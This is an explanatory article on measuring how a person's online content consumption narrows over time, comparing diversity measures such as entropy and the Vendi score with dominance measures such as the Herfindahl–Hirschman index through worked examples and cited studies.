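# Measuring the narrowing of online content consumption with diversity, dominance and recurrence

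## What it means for a person's online consumption to narrow

A person's online consumption narrows when, over time, they see or consume a smaller range of topics, or their attention becomes more concentrated on a few of them. Most research on narrowing concerns platforms with recommender systems, which pick and order items for each user, such as TikTok, YouTube and X. Researchers look for narrowing in records of what people viewed, using three kinds of measure. Diversity is how widely attention spreads across topics, dominance is the share of attention that goes to the leading topics, and recurrence is how topics return over time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined the three in a single score in *Evaluating Cognitive-Behavioral Fixation via Multimodal User Viewing Patterns on Social Media*. The score is intended to detect "cognitive-behavioral fixation", a persistent preoccupation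 with one subject that impairs flexible thinking or daily life.

The American activist Eli Pariser gave the worry behind this research a name in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, recounts the book's opening example, in which two friends of similar background searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill and one got news while the other got investment information. Bruns adds that Pariser never clearly defined the term, so later researchers had to supply their own definitions, and their results are hard to compare.

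### Change and level

*What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) set out to give a definition that researchers could test. It defines a filter bubble as "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time" (quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!*, 2025) that results from the choices of those involved in the recommending. Narrowing is also a decrease over time, but it can have any cause, and it applies to what people consume as well as what a platform recommends. For example, someone who went from twelve topics to six in two months has narrowed, while someone who has watched only chess and cooking for five years has not, even though the first person still has more variety.

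Establishing that a person's consumption has narrowed requires at least two measurements, taken at different dates by the same method. A reader could easily mistake concentration at one date for narrowing. For example, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Information Diets of Social Media Users*, sorted the tweets that 500 randomly chosen Twitter users received in December 2014 into 18 topics. For 80% of the users, one or two topics made up more than half of the total. In the print edition of the New York Times, the largest topic (politics and law) made up about 29%. These users' diets were therefore concentrated compared with the newspaper, but a single month of data cannot show whether they had been any broader in 2013. The paper also remarks that diets may grow more skewed in future, but this is a forecast.

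### From a viewing history to topic shares

Wang and colleagues write a user's history as an ordered sequence h₁, h₂, …, h_T, in which each entry is one viewed post or video with its timestamp. Their data set holds the browsing records of 163 users of X over two months, about 7,200 entries per person. The files that TikTok lets its users download contain only a date and time and a link for each video. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, collected such files from 100 volunteers and worked out viewing times from the gaps between entries. If one video starts at 12:12:12 and the next at 12:12:24, the user watched the first for twelve seconds.

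A link has no topic, so the researcher has to add one. There are several ways to do this:

- People can read the items. Kulshrestha and colleagues showed each newspaper article to five paid online workers and took the majority verdict.
- A topic model, such as latent Dirichlet allocation, finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each text as a mixture of those groups. Wang and colleagues note that such models struggle with short or noisy texts, which is what most posts are.
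- Clustering starts from a numerical representation of each item and puts similar items together. Masood and colleagues used a model that turns a video's pictures and sound into numbers, and then sorted the videos into 100 clusters.
- A language model can name the topics outright. Wang and colleagues had a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) write short topic phrases for each item. They then clustered the phrases into 300 broader topics and had the same model name each cluster.

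Some researchers avoid the problem with a cruder label. In *Measuring online social bubbles*, Nikolov et al. (2015) labeled each page by its website, assuming that ten pages from ten sites provide more diverse exposure than ten pages from one.

The word "topic" therefore covers different things. One of the TikTok clusters contains videos about pets, which most people would call a topic, while another contains videos of people talking into microphones, which is closer to a format. The number of available topics also varies, from 18 to 300 in the studies above, and this affects the result. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (a 2025 paper) cites a finding by Sukiennik, Gao and Li that the filter bubble looks stronger when items are classified more finely. Labels also contain errors, which can make a person appear to have changed when they haven't.

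With labels in place, the arithmetic is short. Take a period, count the items that belong to topic k, and divide by the number of all items in the period:

p_k = n_k / N

This fraction is the topic share, and the shares of all topics add up to 1. An item with several topics needs a rule for how to count it. Kulshrestha and colleagues split each tweet's weight equally among its hashtags and links, so that every tweet still counts as one. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of news readers and AI-written search answers, gives each article an estimated share for every topic and adds these up over all the articles that a reader opened. Masood and colleagues counted minutes instead of items, so a video that the user swiped away after two seconds barely affects the shares.

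Wang and colleagues compute the shares over a window of w days, which they slide along the history so that each date t has its own set of shares for the w days ending at t. Any narrowing appears as a trend across these sets.

A person's consumption can look far narrower over a short window than over a long one. Suppose that someone watches 50 football videos in one week and 50 cooking videos in the next. Each seven-day window contains one topic, but the fourteen-day window contains both in equal parts. The TikTok histories show the same effect. Masood and colleagues found that on a given day, a user spent about half of their viewing time on five of the 100 clusters. Over six months, the top five clusters took up only 21% of the median user's time, because about four of the daily top five changed from one day to the next. That 21% is still about four times the 5% that an even spread over all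 100 clusters would give.

### Exposure and consumption

Topic shares can describe either exposure, which is what a platform shows a person, or consumption, which is what the person opens, watches or reads. Either can narrow without the other. A feed may fill up with football while the person keeps opening the few items about gardening, or the feed may stay mixed while the person starts opening only football items.

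*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), an audit of six months of logs from a mobile news application, shows how far the two lists can differ in practice. Park compared clicks with the recommendation list logged for the same user on the same day. The list contained the clicked article in 11.29% of cases, against 9.13% for a chance baseline from the same dates. Many clicks came by other routes, including headline modules, category tabs, search and notifications. Clicks were also more concentrated on a few categories than the lists were. Among the users with the fullest records, that difference persisted even after Park shortened the lists to match the number of clicks.

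A logged list shows what was available to the user, though some of it may never have appeared on the screen. A click shows that someone opened an article but, as Park notes, not that they read it. Kulshrestha and colleagues had no data on what their users read, so they counted every tweet from a followed account as consumed. Strictly speaking, those tweets are exposure, though of a kind the users had partly chosen. On TikTok, the list of videos shown and the list of videos consumed are nearly the same, since the feed plays one video after another and the user decides only how long to stay. Viewing time is therefore a better guide to consumption there.

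This distinction explains part of the disagreement in the literature. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 empirical studies and found three different phenomena under one label: a narrowing of what the system recommends, a narrowing of what users do, and a reinforcement of what users want. A study of recommendations and a study of clicks can therefore both be right even if they reach opposite conclusions about the same platform.

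### One person and many people

Narrowing concerns variety within one person. People often confuse it with growing sameness between persons, which is a separate matter. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, gave the two exact definitions for a computer simulation in which every item has a genre, expressed as a number on a line. For each user j, they take the mean μ_j and the variance σ_j² of the genres that the user consumed. Then

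- intra-user diversity is the average of σ_j² over all users, i.e. how broadly a typical person consumes;
- inter-user diversity is the variance of μ_j across users, i.e. how far apart people's average tastes lie.

A small example shows why one needs both intra-user and inter-user diversity. One person watches items at 0 and 2, and another watches items at 8 and 10. Each person's items have a variance of 1, so intra-user diversity is 1. Their means are 1 and 9, so inter-user diversity, the variance of those means, is 16. If both people switch to items at 4 and 6, inter-user diversity drops to 0 because they now watch the same things, while intra-user diversity stays at 1. Anwar and colleagues define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, so the effect falls from 16 to 0 even though neither person's consumption has become broader.

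All four combinations of high and low are possible. People may each keep to their own niche, all keep to the same niche, all sample the same wide range, or each range widely around a different centre. Only intra-user diversity bears directly on whether a person's consumption has narrowed. The variance formula does not work for ordinary topic labels such as sport, cooking and politics, because they have no natural order. For these, researchers use topic shares within a person and a measure of overlap between people. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, for example, compared each pair of readers by the similarity of their topic totals.

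Pooled data can completely hide how narrow each person's consumption is. If ten readers each follow a different single topic, the group's combined shares are perfectly even, although each reader's consumption is as narrow as possible. Nikolov et al. faced this problem because their web traffic records from Indiana University did not identify individuals. They then examined Twitter posts and AOL search logs, which did distinguish users, and found a strong correlation between a group's diversity and that of its members. This is reassuring for those two sources, but the correlation is not mathematically guaranteed for others.

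### Topics and viewpoints

Much of the public concern is about politics, and usually about ideological isolation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, describe this as a state in which users meet mostly like-minded people and congenial content, and rarely engage with dissent. Topic shares do not measure it. A person who reads only about politics, but in both left-wing and right-wing newspapers, has a narrow range of topics but still sees opposing views. Someone who reads about ten subjects in a single partisan outlet may see few. Park had article categories but no reliable labels for political slant, and so made no claims about polarisation.

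The same survey also describes "tunnel vision", where discussion of an issue contracts to a few of its aspects. If a reader's articles on climate change start to cover only electric cars, the share of a "climate" topic stays the same, so detecting the change requires a finer set of topics.

### Three histories

"Narrow" has more than one meaning, even once the person, the window and the list are settled. For example, three people might each view 100 items in a week on a platform with ten possible topics.

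| History | Views in the week | Topic shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in each of ten topics | 0.10 each |
| B | 55 in one topic, 5 in each of the other nine | 0.55, and nine of 0.05 |
| C | 20 in each of five topics, none in the other five | five of 0.20, and five of 0 |

A is the least narrow of the three because it covers every topic equally. Whether B or C is the narrowest depends on the concern. C is narrower if the concern is that whole subjects drop out of a person's view, since it lacks half of the ten topics and B covers them all. B is narrower if the concern is that one subject crowds out the rest, since its leading topic takes up more than half of the week, compared with a fifth in C. The standard indices also rank B and C differently. Shannon entropy, a diversity index, is slightly lower for C, while the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a dominance index, is clearly higher for B.

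The same ambiguity arises when a person's consumption changes. A person who goes from A to B, or from A to C, has narrowed on either understanding. A person who goes from B to C has lost five topics, but the leading topic no longer dominates. Range and concentration have both fallen, so whether the person has narrowed depends on which of them the researcher set out to measure. Someone who stays at C all year has not narrowed, because their consumption has not changed.

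The shares also don't show the order of viewing. The person behind C may have watched the five topics in five solid blocks or constantly alternated between them, and the table would look the same. The length of the window affects the shares too. Suppose this person watches five topics one week and the other five the next, again with 20 views in each. Over fourteen days that makes 200 views, 20 in each of ten topics, and the shares match A's exactly.

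## Diversity measures and how widely attention is spread

A diversity measure turns a person's topic shares into one number, which is higher when their attention is more widely spread. The most common one is Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for the study of communication.

### Entropy as average surprise

If we draw a random item from the week of someone who watches almost nothing but football, a football item is hardly surprising, but a gardening item is very surprising. A measure of surprise should therefore be zero for a topic with a share of 1 and grow as the share shrinks. It should also add up over independent draws, so that the surprise of drawing football and then gardening is the sum of the two separate surprises. Because the probability of that pair is the product of the two shares, the measure must turn products into sums, and the only well-behaved functions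 that do so are multiples of the logarithm. This gives log(1/p_k) as the surprise of drawing topic k, where p_k is the topic's share.

Entropy is the average surprise over many draws. Topic k comes up in a fraction p_k of them, so

H = Σ p_k log(1/p_k) = −Σ p_k log p_k

Topics with a share of zero add nothing to H. H is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2, and changing the base only multiplies H by a constant.

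In history A, every topic has a share of 0.10, so every draw has the same surprise and H = ln 10 = 2.303 nats. In B, 55% of draws land on the leading topic, which has a surprise of only 0.598, and the rest land on topics with a surprise of 2.996:

H = 0.55 × 0.598 + 0.45 × 2.996 = 1.677

In C, five topics have equal shares, so H = ln 5 = 1.609. Leinster (2020) proves in *Entropy and Diversity* that H is zero only when one topic has the entire share, and that with K topics it reaches its maximum, ln K, only when all shares are equal. Normalised entropy is H divided by this maximum. With ten possible topics, it is 1 for A, 0.728 for B and 0.699 for C.

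### The effective number of topics

Few people have any feeling for 1.677 nats. The exponential of entropy, exp(H), is easier to interpret, because it is the number of equally consumed topics that would have the same entropy. A has 10 effective topics, B has 5.35 and C has 5. Leinster also explains exp(H) as an average rarity. If 1/p_k expresses how rare topic k is for this person, then exp(H) is the geometric mean of that rarity over everything they viewed:

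exp(H) = (1/p_1)^p_1 × (1/p_2)^p_2 × … × (1/p_K)^p_K

For B this is (1/0.55)^0.55 × 20^0.45, or 1.389 × 3.850, which is again 5.35.

The exponential matters most when a researcher wants to know how much a person has changed. Someone who goes from A to C has lost half of their topics, and their effective number falls by half, from 10 to 5, but their entropy falls by only 30%. The percentage fall in entropy also depends on the starting point. Going from 100 equal topics to 50 lowers entropy by 15%, while going from four to two lowers it by 50%. Leinster gives an example adapted from the ecologist Lou Jost. A plague that wipes out 90% of a million equally common species lowers entropy by 17%, while the loss of one species out of four lowers it by 21%. The effective number falls by 90% in the first case and 25% in the second.

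Normalised entropy has the same defect, because it is entropy divided by a constant. A given difference in nats always corresponds to the same proportional change in the number of effective topics, but the reader has to take the exponential to see it. For example, a fall of 0.693 (ln 2) halves the number.

### Which maximum to divide by

Many researchers prefer normalised entropy because it runs from 0 to 1. To normalise the entropy H, they have to choose whether to divide it by log S or log K, where S is the number of topics a person viewed and K is the number they could have viewed. Both are upper bounds, since H ≤ log S ≤ log K.

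| History | H (nats) | exp(H) | H / log K | H / log S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.303 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.677 | 5.35 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| C | 1.609 | 5 | 0.699 | 1 |

B comes out as more diverse than C with log K, and C as more diverse than B with log S.

Dividing by log S is a poor choice for detecting narrowing because it removes the number of topics from the score and leaves only how evenly the person divides their attention among them. Someone who splits their time equally between two topics gets a 1, and so does someone who splits it equally among fifty. A person who goes from A to C stays at 1, so the score doesn't reflect the loss of five topics. The score can even rise when a topic disappears. Shares of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 give 0.71, but if the person drops the third topic and splits their time equally between the other two, the score rises to 1. With a single topic, the score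 is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Dividing by log K avoids these problems but makes the score depend on the length of the topic list. Attention split equally among five topics scores 0.699 on a list of ten topics and 0.282 on a list of 300, the number Wang and colleagues used, while the effective number is 5 in both cases. Normalized scores for two people, or for one person at two dates, are therefore comparable only if the topic list is the same.

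Vendeville, Giovanidis and colleagues (2022), in *Opening up echo chambers via optimal content recommendation*, scaled by the number of possible categories. They studied the newsfeeds of Twitter users during the 2017 French presidential campaign and labelled each post with one of five parties. Their index is

Φ = K/(K − 1) × Σ p_k (1 − p_k)

where the sum is one minus the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. A feed split equally between two of the five parties scores 0.625, and only a feed with equal shares of all five scores 1. The paper calls the use of entropy "ubiquitous", but its authors preferred this index because it is quadratic in the shares, which makes it much quicker to optimise.

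### Five kinds of cooking

The main objection to entropy is that it depends only on each topic's share of attention and ignores how similar the topics are. Suppose one person divides a week's viewing equally among videos on bread, soup, pasta, grilling and cakes, and another divides it equally among bread, football, chess, gardening and politics. Both have an entropy of 1.609 nats and five effective topics, although most people would say the first person watches only one subject, cooking.

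Anderson, Maystre and colleagues raise this objection against both entropy and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020). In their slides, they compare two listeners who each play three songs ten times. One plays two Beatles songs and John Lennon's "Imagine", and the other plays Slayer, Enya and Miles Davis. Both measures give the two listeners identical values.

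A researcher could merge the five kinds of cooking into one topic, but then the first person drops from five effective topics to one, with no intermediate value possible. The result also depends heavily on how topics are divided. When a topic with share w is split into m equal parts, entropy rises by w log m. For a person who spends half of their time on cooking and half on football, splitting cooking into five equal parts raises the effective number of topics from 2 to 4.47, though their viewing has not changed.

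The science-policy scholar Andy Stirling offered a way to state what is missing. His 2007 framework separates diversity into three components, which *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* defines as follows:

- Variety is the number of categories present. It is 10 for histories A and B and 5 for C.
- Balance is how evenly the items are distributed across those categories. A and C are perfectly balanced and B is not.
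- Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. The shares contain no information about it.

Entropy combines variety and balance but not disparity. Some studies use variety alone. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested an assistant that comments on a user's feed and suggests new directions, and measured breadth by counting categories. Participants explored 7.4 categories on average with the assistant and 4.1 with a chat interface in which they had to speak first. A count is easy to understand, but it gives a category someone glanced at once the same weight as one they spent an hour on.

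Researchers disagree about whether to combine the three components. In *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, Leydesdorff (2018) argues that the standard way of including disparity makes it unclear how variety and balance affect the result. He measures each component separately on a scale from 0 to 1, using the Gini coefficient for balance, and then combines them. The separate values are themselves useful for studying narrowing, because a person may stop following some topics while dividing their time more evenly among the rest.

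### Adding similarity to the shares

The standard way of adding disparity that Leydesdorff criticises is Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao. It requires a dissimilarity d_ij for every pair of topics, from 0 for identical to 1 for wholly unlike:

Q = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j d_ij

Q is the expected dissimilarity between two items drawn at random from the person's history. Suppose any two kinds of cooking have a dissimilarity of 0.2 and any two unrelated topics have one of 1. With five equal topics, two draws come from different topics 80% of the time, so Q is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the cooking enthusiast and 0.80 for the person with five unrelated topics.

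Q has two weaknesses. It changes little when diversity is already high. With n equally viewed and unrelated topics, Q is 1 − 1/n, so it falls only from 0.94 to 0.88 when someone goes from sixteen topics to eight. Q can also rise when someone drops genres, if the ones they keep are very different from each other. For example, four genres might lie on a number line at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with the distance between two genres as their dissimilarity. A person who watches all four equally has a Q of 0.42. If they drop the middle two and split their time equally between the ends, Q rises to 0.50.

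*Measuring Diversity* (2024) treats this kind of behaviour as a fault and sets out three axioms for a reliable measure. Diversity should rise when the items move further apart (monotonicity), rise when a new item replaces a duplicate (uniqueness), and not jump when the items change slightly (continuity). Average distance fails the uniqueness axiom. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) constructs a measure that satisfies all three for points in Euclidean space. The axioms can be disputed, since someone who cares more about contrast than coverage may accept a measure that rates the two ends of the line as more diverse than the whole.

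Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold took a different route in 2012 by generalising the effective number itself. Their formula uses similarities Z_ij, from 0 for wholly unlike to 1 for identical. The first step is to compute how ordinary each topic is for the person, meaning its expected similarity to a random item in their history:

(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

This value replaces the share inside the effective number:

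D = Π_i (1/(Zp)_i)^p_i

If different topics have zero similarity, (Zp)_i is just p_i and D is exp(H). For the cooking enthusiast, with a similarity of 0.8 between any two kinds, each kind has an ordinariness of (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.84, and D is 1/0.84 = 1.19. The person with five unrelated topics stays at 5. D is therefore an effective number of completely dissimilar topics, and a halving means the same thing at every level. (The formula belongs to a family whose other members give more or less weight to rare topics.)

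The similarities between topics are difficult to set. Leinster suggests fixing them one pair at a time. Two equally consumed topics with similarity z have a D of 2/(1 + z), so choosing z means deciding how many topics the pair counts as. If bread and cakes together count as 1.2 topics, z is 0.67. A researcher who starts from distances has to convert them to similarities, and *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives the usual conversion as Z_ij = e^(−u d_ij), where u is a scaling factor. The choice of u can change D greatly. Five equally consumed topics at a distance of 1 from each other make 2.0 effective topics when u is 1 and 4.2 when u is 3.

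Leinster argues that using plain entropy also amounts to such a choice, the extreme one in which different topics have nothing in common, and that entropy always overestimates diversity if they do have something in common. The choice of similarities can also reverse a ranking. In butterfly counts he describes from an Ecuadorian rain forest, the canopy is at least as diverse as the understorey when all species are treated as equally different from one another. With a similarity of 0.5 between species of the same genus, the understorey is more diverse for most weightings of rare species, because most of the canopy's butterflies belong to one genus. The ranking of two viewers could reverse in the same way if one of them mostly watches closely related topics. The Leinster–Cobbold formula still favours extremes, though. On the number line, with similarity equal to one minus distance, D is 1.73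 for all four genres and 2 for just the two at the ends.

### Working from items instead of topics

The generalist–specialist score uses an embedding instead of topic labels. An embedding represents each item as a point in a space, with related items close together. Waller and Anderson developed the score in *Generalists and Specialists* to measure how broadly people take part in online communities, and Anderson and colleagues adapted it to songs. Spotify's embedding has 40 dimensions and comes from a model trained on more than 850 million playlists to predict a song from the songs around it. Two songs are similar in this embedding if people tend to put them in the same playlists.

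If a user played song j w_j times, and s_j is its vector, the first step is to find the centre of everything they played:

μ = Σ_j w_j s_j / Σ_j w_j

The score is then the average cosine similarity between the songs and that centre:

GS = (1/Σ_j w_j) × Σ_j w_j (s_j · μ)/(‖s_j‖ ‖μ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so a high score means a specialist and a low score a generalist, the reverse of entropy. With a cosine of 0.8 between kinds of cooking and 0 between unrelated topics, the cooking enthusiast scores 0.92 and the other person 0.45. *Investigating the Relationship Between User Specialization and Toxicity on Reddit* (2024) describes specialists as having low scores, so the direction is worth checking in each paper.

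The generalist–specialist score (GS) is closely tied to Rao's measure (Q). If all vectors have length 1, the average of s_j · μ/‖μ‖ is ‖μ‖, and ‖μ‖² is the average cosine similarity between two random plays. With dissimilarity defined as one minus the cosine, this gives GS = √(1 − Q). The two measures then rank all users identically, so the generalist–specialist score also favours extremes. It adds the embedding, which supplies consistent similarities for millions of items. In practice, this changes the results less than the Beatles example might suggest. Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between the score and entropy over genres, so the two measures largely identify the same users as broad listeners, with a fair number of exceptions.

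Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, also start from similarities between items, but their measure is an effective number. For n items, they put the similarities into an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and find the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the collection divides into independent directions of variation. If all items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. If all are completely dissimilar, each is 1/n. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

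VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

A Vendi score of v means that the collection is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples (*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, 2025). If items on the same topic count as identical and items on different topics as completely dissimilar, the score is exp(H), and history B again gets 5.35. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to versions that differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds.

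On the number line, the Vendi score is 2.7 for all four genres and 2 for the two ends, so it avoids the reversal in this example. Its input requirement is stricter, however, because the table of similarities must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. A table filled in by hand can easily break this rule. If someone rates food and travel as 0.9 similar, travel and hiking as 0.9, and food and hiking as 0, one eigenvalue is negative and the score is undefined. Similarities computed as inner products of embedding vectors always meet this requirement. They also keep the computation manageable, since it then grows in proportion to the number of items instead of its cube.

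The measures give these results for the two people with five equal topics:

| Measure | Input besides the shares | Five kinds of cooking | Five unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, exp(H) | None | 5 | 5 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | A dissimilarity for each pair | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Leinster–Cobbold diversity | A similarity for each pair | 1.19 | 5 |
| Generalist–specialist score (low = broad) | A vector for each item | 0.92 | 0.45 |
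| Vendi score | A positive semidefinite similarity for each pair | 1.94 | 5 |

Every measure except the effective number gives the two people different values. Using the same similarities, the Leinster–Cobbold formula gives the cooking enthusiast barely more than one topic, while the Vendi score gives nearly two. Nothing about the person determines which value is right, so values from different measures should not be compared.

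Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures, including the Vendi score. They built series of five collections, each with 10,000 items, and changed only one component of diversity within each series: variety, balance or disparity. They then checked whether each measure ranked the five collections correctly. Some series used simulated points and others used Wikipedia sentences. No measure responded to just one component, and disparity was the hardest to detect. On the sentences, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, graph entropy, which first links the items into a network.

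Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance because it did poorly on the sentences. For a fixed number of items, it ranks collections exactly as Rao's quadratic entropy does with the same distances, so their advice also counts against the generalist–specialist score. The evidence is not conclusive, because the results varied with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong only on balance with a third. The test also used sentences from an encyclopaedia, which are unlike a person's viewing history.

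Spotify retrains its embedding every day, which makes narrowing harder to measure because a listener's score could change from one month to the next even if they played the same songs. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by using the embedding from a single day, the last in their main data set.

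## Dominance measures and the share of the leading topics

A dominance measure is higher when a few topics take up more of a person's attention. The simplest one is the top share, which is the share of the most consumed topic. It is 0.10 for history A, 0.55 for B and 0.20 for C. The top share is easy to explain but ignores how consumption is divided among the other topics. Someone with a top share of 0.55 may spend the remaining 45% on one other topic or on nine small ones.

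A researcher can measure more than the leading topic by adding up the shares of the top k topics. Economists do the same with the largest firms in an industry and call the sum a concentration ratio. The choice of k is arbitrary and can change which case looks more concentrated. The top three topics take up 65% of the week in B and 60% in C, so B looks more concentrated, but the top four take up 70% in B and 80% in C, so C does. The ratio also doesn't reflect how attention divides within the top k. In an example from Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), one firm has half of the market and the next three have 10% each. The four firms' combined share is 80%, the same as in a market where four firms have 20% each.

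"Top ten" can also mean the ten topics that readers as a group consumed most, as it does in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. These topics made up 40.7% of the average reader's consumption with ordinary search and 36.7% with AI-written answers. This share measures mainstream taste, so someone who reads only about one obscure topic scores zero, although their consumption is as concentrated as possible.

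### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) uses all the shares, but squares them before adding them up:

HHI = Σ p_k²

Squaring shrinks small shares much more than large ones. A topic with a share of 0.50 adds 0.25 to the index, while a topic with a tenth of that share adds only a hundredth as much. For the three histories:

- A: 10 × 0.10² = 0.10
- B: 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.3025 + 0.0225 = 0.325
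- C: 5 × 0.20² = 0.20

The index reaches its maximum of 1 when one topic has a 100% share. Competition authorities square percentages instead of fractions, so their version has a maximum of 10,000, and B would score 3,250 on it.

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the index in a 1945 book on foreign trade, where he used its square root to measure how concentrated countries' imports and exports were. Orris Herfindahl used the version without the root in his 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. Hirschman wanted to measure what he called "control by the few", which can arise because a few producers are much larger than the rest or because there are only a few producers. The usual measures of income inequality detect only the first. Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, show how HHI captures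 both by rewriting it for K topics as

HHI = 1/K + Σ (p_k − 1/K)²

The first term grows as the number of topics falls, and the second grows as the shares become more unequal. For B, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.225. For C, the terms are 0.20 and 0 if K counts only the five topics viewed. If K counts all ten topics, they are 0.10 and 0.10. The total is 0.20 either way, because a topic with a share of zero adds nothing to a sum of squares.

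Adajar and colleagues point out that squaring the shares has a simple interpretation in ecology, where Edward Simpson published the same formula in 1949. HHI is the probability that two random draws give the same topic when the first item is put back before the second draw. That probability is 32.5% for B and 20% for C. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is an effective number of topics, because n equally consumed topics have an HHI of 1/n. It is 10 for A, 3.08 for B and 5 for C.

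### Why entropy and HHI rank B and C differently

B is slightly more diverse than C by entropy (5.35 effective topics against 5) but clearly more concentrated by HHI (3.08 against 5). The two indices disagree because they weight B's nine small topics differently. These topics hold 45% of the views and supply 80% of B's entropy (1.348 of 1.677 nats), because entropy gives rare topics more weight relative to their share. They supply only 7% of its HHI (0.0225 of 0.325) and have no effect on the top share.

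The gap becomes much wider if the person keeps the leading topic at 55% and spreads the other 45% over ninety topics instead of nine. The effective number from entropy then rises from 5.35 to 15.1, while the one from HHI rises only from 3.08 to 3.28. Entropy is therefore better suited to studying the loss of topics, and HHI to studying the dominance of a single topic.

### Hill's family of diversity numbers

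In 1973, the ecologist Mark Hill showed that these indices belong to a single family. Its members differ only in a number q, called the order:

D_q = (Σ p_k^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum covers only topics with a share above zero. At order 0, every such topic adds 1, so D_0 is the number of topics viewed. At order 2, the exponent outside the brackets is −1, so D_2 is 1/HHI.

D_1 is defined as a limit because the exponent 1/(1−q) is undefined at q = 1. The logarithm of D_q is ln(Σ p_k^q) divided by 1 − q, and both the numerator and denominator approach zero as q approaches 1. Their ratio therefore approaches the ratio of their derivatives, which is Σ p_k ln p_k divided by −1. This is the entropy H, so D_1 = exp(H). As q grows without limit, the largest share outweighs all smaller ones in the sum, and D_q approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

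| Order q | Equivalent to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of topics viewed | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | exp(H) | 10 | 5.35 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/HHI | 10 | 3.08 | 5 |
| ∞ | 1/top share | 10 | 1.82 | 5 |

The columns for A and C are constant because the topics within each have equal shares. B starts above C and falls below it at an order of about 1.1. Leinster proves that D_q never rises as q increases. He also describes each D_q as an average of the rarities 1/p_k, weighted by the shares. This average is the arithmetic mean at order 0, the geometric mean at order 1, the harmonic mean at order 2, and the smallest rarity at order infinity. The choice of index therefore determines how much rare topics count.

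With so many indices available, a researcher might pick the one that supports the desired conclusion. Leinster recommends plotting D_q for all orders from zero upwards, which he calls a diversity profile. Every order gives the same ranking unless the profiles cross. Crossings are common in ecology. In data on marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. That count includes disagreements with the plain number of species, so it doesn't measure how often entropy and HHI disagree with each other.

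*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* points out that all Hill numbers, like entropy, ignore similarity between topics. The person who watches five kinds of cooking therefore has a top share of only 0.20. Similarly, in the data of Wang and colleagues, three of one user's five most frequent topics were "Culinary Delights and Recipes", "Culinary Exploration" and "Culinary Diversity", so the top share could include at most one of them.

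### Are diversity and dominance separate dimensions?

Wang and colleagues measure diversity by normalised entropy and dominance by HHI, and describe the two as separate "core behavioral dimensions". This separation has little mathematical basis, because both indices are functions of the same topic shares. Economists use HHI, the sum of the squared shares, to measure concentration, and ecologists subtract the same sum from one to measure diversity.

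Because D_q never rises with q, 1/HHI cannot exceed exp(H), so a person with two effective topics by entropy must have an HHI of at least 0.5. A high HHI does not guarantee a low exp(H), however, because the person may also have many small topics, as in the example with ninety. HHI is more closely tied to the top share, since it always lies between the square of that share and the share itself.

When viewing changes over time, entropy and HHI usually both show narrowing or both show broadening. If a person shifts some viewing from a less watched topic to a more watched one and changes nothing else, entropy falls and HHI rises. The changes from A to B and from A to C consist entirely of such shifts. The indices can give conflicting results only when some shifts concentrate attention and others spread it. The change from B to C includes both kinds, because it drops five small topics but also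 shrinks the leading one.

Three annotators labelled 30 users as fixated or not fixated, and Wang and colleagues checked how well different combinations of measures reproduced the labels. Diversity alone had an accuracy of 0.830 and an F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, of 0.667. Adding dominance to diversity, or to diversity and recurrence together, did not change accuracy, F1, precision or recall. This suggests that dominance was redundant for this task, though 30 users are few and a yes-or-no label can stay the same even when the underlying score changes. Diversity and dominance were not fully interchangeable, since the F1 score was 0.667 when diversity was combined with recurrence and 0.638 when dominance was.

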